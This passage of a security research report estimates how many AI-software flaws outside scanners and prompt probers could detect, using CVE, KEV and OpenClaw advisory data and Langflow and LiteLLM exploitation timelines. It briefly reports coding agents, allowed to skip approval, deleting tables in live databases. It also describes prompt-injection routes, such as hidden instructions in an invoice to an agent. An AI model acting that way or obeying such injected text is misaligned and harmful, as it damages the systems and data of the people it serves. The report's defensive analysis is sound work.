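| The same tools with accounts | 21% | 10% |
| A perfect outside tool | 44% | 21% |
| Prompt prober | 1–5% | 0.5–2% |

The right-hand column is the weaker one because it rests on two assumptions. The first, that all hardware flaws are out of reach, is nearly true. The second, that everything else resembles the programs Wang and colleagues studied, seems too generous for TensorFlow, a library that other programs use and that usually has no endpoint of its own.

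Researchers could replace all this with a proper measurement. They could draw 400 AI CVEs at random, have two people apply the four conditions to each, and publish the grades, which would take a few weeks. If the true share is around 20%, a sample of that size would estimate it to within about four percentage points.

### The estimate for prompt probers

The upper figure of 5% comes from assuming that a prober could find all 24 flaws in Wang and colleagues' set in which prompt injection leads to something worse. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness, lists automated prompting among the ways to detect prompt injection, so this is conceivable in principle.

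The lower figure, 0.9% of the 2,888 flaws, counts only 27 of the 41 that Ma, Rong and colleagues identified. In these 27, a program runs code or a query written by the model. They are the easiest to detect because the result often appears in the reply. When a model misuses a tool, the effect may appear elsewhere, like the approved invoice in RentDesk's ledger. The probing tool needs a browser to detect that a page displays output unsafely.

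Detecting even the 0.9% requires a success check that looks for the right thing. Suppose a chatbot answers arithmetic questions by running code that its model writes. An attacker could ask a question that makes the server run other code and print the result. A detector trained to spot insults or instructions for making weapons would not flag the output, which would look like a harmless number. The tester would have to plan for this, for example by asking for a value that only code running on the server could produce.

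Prompt probers can find only a tiny part of the recorded flaws, so they aren't enough to test a whole product. But that share is a poor measure of how well the tools work, because the record contains hardly any of the jailbreaks they were built to find.

### A check against OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a useful test of these figures because critics of scanning worry most about agents. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 OpenClaw advisories by the part of the system an attacker would go through.

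The biggest group, with 121 advisories (26%), concerns the gateway, which accepts network connections and passes messages between all the other parts. Another 119 (25%) concern the links to messaging services. In many of these, OpenClaw kept a list of people allowed to give the agent orders but identified them by details that users could change, so a stranger could pass for somebody on the list. A tester with an ordinary messaging account could try this and see whether the agent replied.

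These two groups make up 51% of the advisories, more than the 44% for a perfect tool. The share that can actually be reached from an endpoint must be lower, because the gateway normally asks for credentials and some of its flaws are useful only to people who already have them. Most of the remaining advisories concern what happens after a request arrives, such as how OpenClaw decides which commands are safe to run or how well it isolates them.

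Eleven advisories (2.3%) concern the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. That share fits the range of 1–5%, but it's surprisingly low for an agent that reads strangers' messages all day. A project can't publish a fix for prompt injection as it can for a missing check, so a single unsolved weakness in the model produces few advisories however often attackers could use it. This is a better explanation for the low share than prompt injection being rarer than critics think.

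The gateway also had more flaws rated critical (7) or high (47) than any other part. At least in OpenClaw, then, the part of the system that an outsider can reach includes serious flaws. But counting advisories one at a time can miss the worst attacks. Suwansathit and colleagues combined three flaws, none rated critical, into a complete route from a model's tool call to control of the host machine.

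### Recognising known flaws

All these estimates are about *discovering* flaws. Once a flaw is public, a scanner can often recognise it from a version number, as with Bleeding Llama.

Wang and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected services, to look for the 21 projects affected by the 233 remotely exploitable flaws. Of 353,211 addresses in FOFA's index, 63,243 responded. They compared each program's version with the versions listed in the advisories and found that 28,870 services, or 46% of those that responded, had at least one of the flaws. These vulnerable services had between four and five of the flaws each on average.

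Version numbers can be misleading, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and a vulnerable version isn't always exploitable. But even if a third of the matches were wrong, nearly 20,000 services would remain.

Three programs, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for 92% of the vulnerable services in the survey. A scanner that recognised only old versions of these three would cover a small part of the list of flaws, but it would warn almost every owner who needed a warning. The share of flaws a tool can find is a poor guide to the share of owners it can help, because a bug in an obscure library and a bug in Ollama each count once in the record.

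### Bug bounties and incident lists

Bounty programmes influence the record because hunters look for flaws that somebody will pay for. Of the 529 flaws that Wang and colleagues studied, 348 came from huntr, a bounty programme for open-source AI software. Anyone can download such software, read its code and attack a private copy. These hunters have little reason to probe other people's products from outside, so the record fills with flaws that are easiest to find in the code.

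The AI cases from TrendAI's own bounty programme, the Zero Day Initiative, are weighted even more towards software that outsiders can't reach. Nvidia accounted for 15 of the 35 cases, and Tencent for 8. TrendAI also lists 21 flaws found by a tool that reads source code. In at least 12 of them, a program loads untrusted data, often a model file, and runs code hidden in it. Only a few look like flaws that an outside request might reveal, such as a missing login in Nvidia's AIStore or weak password rules in MLflow.

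HackerOne's record looks very different because it includes about a thousand automated reports from XBOW's agent. HackerOne covers products of all kinds, mostly ones that companies run themselves, so those reports don't reveal the share for AI products. But they show how much the share can depend on the choice of list. TrendAI's 35 cases would make outside probing look nearly useless, while XBOW's reports would give a share of 100%, because automated probing found all of them.

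Lists of AI incidents are biased in another way. The OECD's monitor, for example, has entries for DeepSeek's database and the Bondu toys because the press covered them. Journalists are much more interested in children's chat logs than in memory errors in graphics drivers, so an incident list probably contains more open databases than the CVE record and fewer flaws known only within the security industry. It is a better guide to harm that became public, but the missing percentage can't be calculated from it either.

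### What the record leaves out

Neither DeepSeek's exposed database nor the flaw in McKinsey's Lilli has a CVE, which is normal for a service that only one company runs. A CVE lets many people refer to the same flaw and check whether their own copy of the software has it, but nobody outside the company has a copy of such a service to check.

For years, the rules for assigning CVEs shut out most cloud services. One criterion, as the Cloud Security Alliance has explained, was that customers controlled the affected software. The current rules allow CVEs for hosted services and forbid companies to refuse one merely because the product is in the cloud or uses AI. But in many cases the rules use only the word "should" for assigning one, which the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* defines as a recommendation.

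Some companies assign CVEs when they don't have to. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud decided to assign them to critical flaws even when customers don't need to take any action. OpenAI also has a policy for assigning CVEs, but the popup flaw that broke ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode never got one. Less serious flaws in hosted assistants probably appear in the published record even less often, especially if the company finds and fixes them itself.

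Problems with a model's behaviour are also hard to fit into the CVE system. NVIDIA argues that when an attacker uses clever queries to extract training data, the model "is behaving as expected", so the protection has to come from the system around it. A working group of the CVE programme has drafted guidance on when issues such as prompt injection should get a CVE. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, the group thinks most of the issues are in applications, not models. If companies follow such guidance, prompt injection could make up a larger share of the record without happening more often.

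Configuration mistakes are the biggest gap in the published record. DeepSeek's ClickHouse server was open to anyone who contacted it, but the software was working as designed, so there was no faulty version to list in a CVE. Lovable's apps are a partial exception, but a single disputed CVE covers the databases of a great many customers. UpGuard alone found 16,326 readable Supabase databases in 2026, nearly three times the number of AI CVEs from the previous eight years. Not all of them belonged to AI products or held anything private, and counts of exposed databases and software bugs aren't directly comparable. Still, the record clearly misses most of what exposure scanners are best at finding.

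It also misses mistakes that no outsider could see. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had told their coding agents not to ask for approval before each command. The agents could also reach the company's live databases. During ordinary work, two of the agents deleted temporary tables there. No data was lost, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting important tables. Every program worked as documented, so there was nothing to patch.

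Salomon and colleagues, who work for the company Bluebear Security, propose a new kind of record for such cases. Their example is convincing even if one rejects the proposal. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) looks for similar problems in what OpenClaw's users wrote on Reddit and GitHub, because tests and advisories often miss misconfigurations and failures in everyday use.

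These gaps affect the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose the record contains 100 flaws and outside tools could have found 20 of them. Adding 100 unrecorded open databases that a scanner can detect would raise the share from 20% to 60%, while adding 100 unrecorded prompt injections that nobody can see from outside would lower it to 10%. Both sides of the debate can therefore correctly say that the record omits flaws that support their case, but nobody has counted the missing flaws well enough to say whether the true share is higher or lower than the recorded one.

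## Whether attackers use the flaws that scanners can see

Attackers exploit only a small fraction of published flaws, so a tool that can find 11% of the flaws on record might catch most of the ones that lead to break-ins, or none of them. The best public evidence of which flaws attackers exploit is the KEV catalog, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws once it has evidence of exploitation.

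Twelve entries for AI products appeared in the catalog between May 2025 and early September 2026. Attackers could exploit seven of them over the internet without an account, and none required tricking a language model. This supports the view that scanning is undervalued, but less than it first seems to, because scanners could recognise most of these flaws once somebody had published them but would have discovered few of them, and because prompt injection hardly ever gets into a catalog of this kind, however often criminals use it.

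### Langflow: attacks within 20 hours

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Users can make a workflow public so that visitors can run it without logging in. The flaw CVE-2026-33017 was in the route that prepares a public workflow. The route let visitors submit their own workflow in place of the stored one, and a workflow's blocks can contain Python code. Langflow ran that code without restrictions, so a stranger could take over the server with a single request.

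The Langflow advisory came out on the evening of 17 March 2026. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the cloud-security company put vulnerable copies online as decoys within hours, and the first attack arrived about 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had published demonstration code by then, but the advisory named the route and explained the mistake in enough detail for attackers to work out an exploit.

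The first four attacking addresses sent the same harmless command and had the server report the result to a machine the attacker controlled. Their requests included the name of Nuclei, the scanner whose template also matched DeepSeek's open database. Nuclei's official collection had no template for this flaw, so somebody had written a private one in less than a day, which gave at least one attacker a working scanner check before most defenders had one.

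Other attackers followed with their own scripts and read the passwords and API keys stored on the decoys. Sysdig saw six addresses in 48 hours, but thinks one operator probably controlled the first four and another the last two. The well-known 20-hour figure may therefore reflect the speed of only two operators. CISA added the flaw to the catalog on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it, according to GCVE's copy of the entry.

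This flaw would have been hard to find with an outside tool. Langflow's developers had left the route open on purpose, so finding it open wasn't suspicious, and a tool would have had to build a workflow with code in the right place. According to the title of an article linked from MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017*, the flaw was found by reading Langflow's code. It was *partly visible* until the advisory came out, after which anybody with the right template could test for it.

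### LiteLLM: 36 hours, or five days

A LiteLLM gateway holds a company's keys for model providers, and each program that uses the gateway sends its own key with every request. In versions affected by CVE-2026-42208, LiteLLM checked that key by pasting it into a database command. The check ran before LiteLLM had authenticated the sender, so anyone who could reach the gateway could send text that changed the command. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208*, an attacker could read the gateway's database and possibly change it.

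The flaw is an SQL injection, which testing tools were looking for long before LiteLLM existed. A tool that ran its usual tests on the login header as well as on ordinary fields could probably have found it, for example by making the database pause. The flaw's grade is therefore *could have been found by a tool*.

Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that Sysdig's researchers saw the first attack 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database on 24 April. LiteLLM's developers had published the advisory on their own project page on 20 April, more than five days before that attack. Clark reasonably counts from the later date because automatic alerts to defenders depend on the global database. But an attacker who watched LiteLLM's page would have had a four-day head start on anyone who waited for an alert.

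The attacker's first requests went straight for the three tables that hold secrets, and when one table name failed, the attacker retried it with LiteLLM's unusual capitalization. Someone running a general-purpose scanner wouldn't behave this way, and Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's code or had help from a language model. The last request was a crude catch-all, which suggests that a program had reached the end of its list. Clark saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen key, and presents the case as a fast and precise attempt rather than a confirmed break-in.

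### The AI entries in the KEV catalog

The catalog has no category for AI, so any list of AI entries involves some judgement. The security company Expel listed eleven in August 2026. One is Trivy, a program that checks other software for flaws. Somebody had inserted malicious code into it. This report leaves Trivy out because it isn't an AI product. Expel's list omits n8n, a work-automation program that many people use to build AI agents, which is also in the catalog. SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* covers that entry.

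On 2 September CISA added a third LiteLLM flaw to its list of exploited flaws, along with flaws in Kestra and Starlette (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Kestra and Starlette are general-purpose programs that some AI products rely on, and the table omits them too. *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (Markovic, 2026) and *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describe additions from October and November, none of them in AI products.

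The grades below apply to *discovering* each flaw from outside, before anyone had published it. They are judgements based on the public descriptions, some of which are short.

| Flaw | Added to KEV | What an attacker needs | Grade for discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | Access to the server over a network | Partly visible |
| n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | March 2026 | An account | Partly visible |
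| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | Access to the server over a network | Partly visible |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 8 May 2026 | Access to the server over a network | Could have been found by a tool |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-34291 | 21 May 2026 | A logged-in user who opens a malicious page | Partly visible |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | 8 June 2026 | An account | Partly visible |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July 2026 | An account | Partly visible |
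| Langflow, CVE-2026-0770 | 21 July 2026 | Access to the server over a network | Partly visible |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | 5 August 2026 | Access to the server over a network | Partly visible |
| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | 17 August 2026 | A developer who opens a malicious page | Not visible from an endpoint |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-64849 | 19 August 2026 | Access to the server over a network | Partly visible |
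| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | 2 September 2026 | Access to the server over a network | Could have been found by a tool |

The newest LiteLLM flaw is the easiest to detect, because a tester only has to send a made-up login token and see whether LiteLLM accepts it. A stranger who sent one could get a valid session, which might give access to the tools a company had connected to the gateway.

The LiteLLM flaw from June is simple too, but the tester needs an account. LiteLLM let users preview a connection to a tool before saving it, and the preview accepted the command for starting the tool (The Hacker News, 2026). Any logged-in user could therefore enter their own command, and LiteLLM would run it on the server.

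Arghire (2026) reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that hackers stole credentials through a flaw in MLflow, a program for managing machine-learning models. The flaw needs no login. MLflow can send a message to another web address when something happens, and users can test this feature first. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849*, MLflow checked that the address was allowed but then followed any redirect from it. An attacker could supply an allowed address that redirected to the cloud provider's internal services, and MLflow would return the reply.

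Tools usually test for this kind of flaw by checking whether the server will contact an address they control. That would prove nothing here, because the feature is meant to contact outside addresses. The tool would have had to redirect the server to an internal address and look for the result.

The grades matter less to a server's owner than to a researcher. Once an advisory is out, a scanner can test for the seven flaws that need only network access, or flag all twelve if it can read the software's version number. Attackers can do the same, as they did with Langflow.

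Seven out of twelve is 58%. By the previous section's estimate, a stranger without an account could reach about 22% of the recorded flaws in language-model software. That figure is half of the 44% that are remotely exploitable, and the half is a guess. So exploited flaws seem easier to reach from outside than recorded flaws in general.

The sample is tiny, though. Even if the twelve were a random draw, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. They aren't random, because nine come from just two programs, Langflow and LiteLLM. AI products also account for less than 1% of CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which already had 1,414 entries in September 2025.

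### Langflow's six flaws

Langflow has half of the AI entries, and its six flaws show how much an attacker's needs can vary within one program:

- **No login.** Four of the flaws need only a connection to the server. Expel describes CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0770 and CVE-2026-33017 as gaps in authentication. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) explains that CVE-2026-9198 lets a stranger combine several API functions to run code.
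- **A logged-in user's browser.** With CVE-2025-34291, Langflow accepted requests from any website. If a logged-in user opened a malicious page in another tab, the page could act as that user and take over the session.
- **An account.** With CVE-2026-55255, Langflow checked that a user had logged in but not that the user owned the workflow. Anyone with an account could run another person's workflow by giving its identifier.

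The last of these is the same kind of mistake as the one in RentDesk's repair requests, and it is *partly visible* for the same reason.

A scanner can test for the browser flaw without a victim, although an attacker needs one to exploit it. The scanner can send Langflow a request labelled as coming from an unknown website and check whether the reply permits it. Permission is only a hint of the flaw, because some servers permit such requests harmlessly, but it would show a person where to look.

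The three groups differ less on a carelessly installed server. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told The Stack that Langflow comes with its login switched off. If nobody has switched it on, an attacker probably doesn't need an account to exploit a flaw that nominally requires one.

Expel recommends turning on Langflow's login, and thinks this would close all three authentication gaps it describes. That is doubtful for CVE-2026-33017, because the vulnerable route works without a login by design. An owner would need a separate login in front of Langflow, a firewall, or the corrected version.

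In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck saw attackers exploit a Langflow flaw that isn't among these six. They used CVE-2026-5027, a flaw in how Langflow named uploaded files, to write what looked like test files on VulnCheck's decoys. The Stack noted a week later that CISA still hadn't added the flaw to its catalog. A flaw's absence from the catalog is therefore weak evidence that nobody has exploited it, though a listing is good evidence that somebody has.

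### Ray: a flaw that attackers used and no outside scan would show

Ray spreads heavy computing jobs over many processors, and developers often run it on their own machines. It accepts commands through a web interface, so if a developer visits a malicious website, code on that page can try to send commands to Ray through the developer's browser.

Browsers normally attach a label beginning with "Mozilla" to each request, and Ray used that label to recognise and block requests from web pages. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, explains that a browser can change the label, which made the protection useless. A developer could lose control of a machine just by opening a malicious page.

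This attack works even if the machine accepts no connections from the internet. An exposure scanner could check every port on the company's network from outside, correctly find no trace of Ray, and report no problem. Software installed on the developer's machine could easily find the flaw, because every version of Ray before 2.52.0 has it.

Of the twelve flaws, only the one in Ray is completely invisible from outside. But researchers are less likely to notice attacks of this kind than attacks on Langflow, because a decoy server wouldn't normally open malicious web pages. CISA learned of at least one such attack, which suggests there may be others.

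### What Expel's percentages mean

Expel's August analysis is the most direct attempt to connect exploited AI flaws with what scanners detect. Expel monitors over 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 AI vendors and reports evidence of exploits for 4.2% of them. It then examined whether the scanner vendors Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had published a check for each of the riskiest flaws in ten products. Coverage ranged from 100% for Langflow and Ollama to 22% for Hugging Face's software.

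Expel counted 33 flaws with exploit evidence in the ten products, which have 770 CVEs between them. That is 4.3% of the 770 but 2.6% of the 1,250, so the 4.2% is not a measurement of all 1,250.

The real number could also be higher than 33. Langflow has six of the flaws, and each of the other nine products has exactly three. Attackers are unlikely to have spread their efforts so evenly. Expel appears to have picked the top three for each product and counted only those.

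It could also be lower, because Expel's term "exploit evidence" covers published demonstration code and high EPSS scores, neither of which shows that an attack has happened. EPSS scores estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and one of the flaws listed for Claude has a score under 1%.

The coverage figures are even less precise. With three flaws and three scanners, most products have only nine possible checks. Hugging Face's 22% is two out of nine, and the 44% for Claude, Gradio, LangChain and OpenClaw is four out of nine. If a scanner company added one check, any of these figures would rise by 11 percentage points.

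Expel's text and its summary table also disagree in places:

| Product | In the summary table | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 82 CVEs | 55 CVEs |
| OpenClaw | 102 CVEs | 96 CVEs |
| LiteLLM | 35 CVEs, 78% coverage | 8 CVEs (40 available), 89% coverage |
| n8n | 78% coverage | 66% coverage |

Some of the CVE counts may have changed while Expel was writing, because new flaws appear daily. Coverage differs by one check in each case.

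Expel counted a flaw as covered if the scanner company had published an identifier for it, whether or not the scanner could see the flaw from outside. Many of the checks counted this way log in to a machine, or run on it, and read the versions of the installed programs. Claude Code, which accounts for the three Claude flaws, runs on a developer's computer and doesn't answer requests from the internet, so a check for it needs inside access. Expel looked at only one group of Tenable's checks and left out others that also cover AI flaws, so the true coverage may be somewhat better.

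Expel found that the three scanners had 31 of 33 possible checks (94%) for the AI flaws in the KEV catalog, a far higher share than for most of the ten products. Expel suggests that this is because news of an attack prompts the scanner companies to write a check, not because attackers use flaws that scanners can already see. High coverage of exploited flaws is useful to customers, but it is weak evidence that the scanners would have warned them before the attacks began.

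### Attackers who scan find what scanning finds

The main objection to this evidence is that it comes from the attacks that are easiest to observe. Researchers learn about these attacks from decoy servers, which record attackers who scan the internet, and such attackers naturally exploit flaws that scanning reveals. A supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice to RentDesk never touches a decoy, so this evidence would miss the attack.

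This objection is strong. Sysdig's reports on Langflow and LiteLLM, VulnCheck's sightings, and the 90 days of Wiz records that eSecurity Planet cites all come from decoys. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* describes a Chinese-speaking group whose AI agent searched for flaws in internet-facing systems and tried others when one attack failed. An agent like this will never find evidence that prompt injection works, because it isn't looking for prompt injection flaws.

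Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks on exposed servers and 100 prompt injections in a year, and researchers notice 60 of the first kind and 2 of the second. Attacks on exposed servers will then make up 97% of the publicly recorded attacks, even though they were only half of the attacks carried out.

The KEV catalog lists only flaws with CVEs, which prompt injections seldom get. The twelve entries would therefore probably include no prompt injections whether such attacks were rare or common. Expel calls prompt injection the most severe way of exploiting Claude, but doesn't report how often attackers have used it. How much harm criminals have caused with prompt injection in 2025 and 2026 is still unknown.

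But the same filter also keeps out configuration mistakes such as DeepSeek's open database, so the catalog undercounts both sides' favourite flaws.

Some of the evidence comes from real systems rather than decoys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks that Microsoft's researchers investigated on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways. The intruders collected passwords, made sure they could get back in, and mined cryptocurrency. Attackers can mine cryptocurrency on anyone's computer, so it makes sense for them to scan for any open server. An attacker who wanted one company's takeover plans would probably choose a different method and would try harder not to be noticed.

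Because of this selection effect, the absence of prompt injection from lists of exploited flaws doesn't show that it is unimportant. The advice to close exposed servers still holds, because if attackers find a server by scanning, its owner could have found it the same way, even if many other attacks go unseen.

Researchers could reduce the uncertainty with a different kind of decoy: an AI agent with a mailbox, a plausible job and some fake secrets. They could publish its address where suppliers and salespeople would find it, then count the messages that contain hidden instructions. This would still miss attackers who choose their victims carefully, but it would record attacks that a decoy server can't.

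### A monthly scan is too slow

A scanner that can recognise a flaw still has to find it before attackers exploit it. If a company scans once every 30 days and an advisory appears at a random time between scans, the chance that the next scan falls within 20 hours of the advisory is 20/720, or about 3%. The chance is 12% with weekly scans and 83% with daily scans.

Daily scanning wouldn't have been enough to protect Langflow users. When Sysdig published its report two days after the advisory, the public Nuclei collection still had no template for the flaw, so a scan that relied on it would have missed the flaw. A company that learned of the flaw also had to install the corrected version, which Sysdig says takes a median of about 20 days.

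Waiting for CISA to add a flaw to its catalog takes longer still. CISA added the Langflow flaw eight days after the advisory. It added the LiteLLM flaw 14 days after the advisory reached GitHub's global database, and then gave agencies only three days to act, according to GCVE's copy of the entry. The catalog is a good guide to which flaws deserve attention, but it can't provide warning of the first attacks.

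Agnidipta Sarkar of ColorTokens, quoted in SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*, thinks the old habit of patching within 30 days is probably over. Julian Brownlow Davies of Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, told SC Media that companies now have less trouble finding flaws than working out which of their many findings put something important at risk.

Slower scans still have some use, because attackers keep returning to old flaws. n8n's developers fixed their flaw in December 2025, and CISA listed it in March 2026. CISA's *Alerts* reports that a Microsoft Office flaw from 2009 was added to the catalog in April 2026. A monthly scan can still help a company that runs outdated software months after the fix, provided nobody has already broken in.

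Scanning helps most when it happens before a flaw is known. Censys counted about 7,000 Langflow servers on the open internet, according to The Stack. Sherlock told the site that teams often put such servers online for a demonstration, and then nobody takes responsibility for updating them. Occasional scans miss many of the servers because individual developers put them up and take them down as needed. He recommends searching for them continuously and flagging new ones within hours.

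A scanner that only recognises Langflow can find a forgotten Langflow server even if it has no information about any flaw in the software. A company that found such a server on 1 March 2026 and put it behind a firewall would not have needed to install an update within 20 hours on 17 March.
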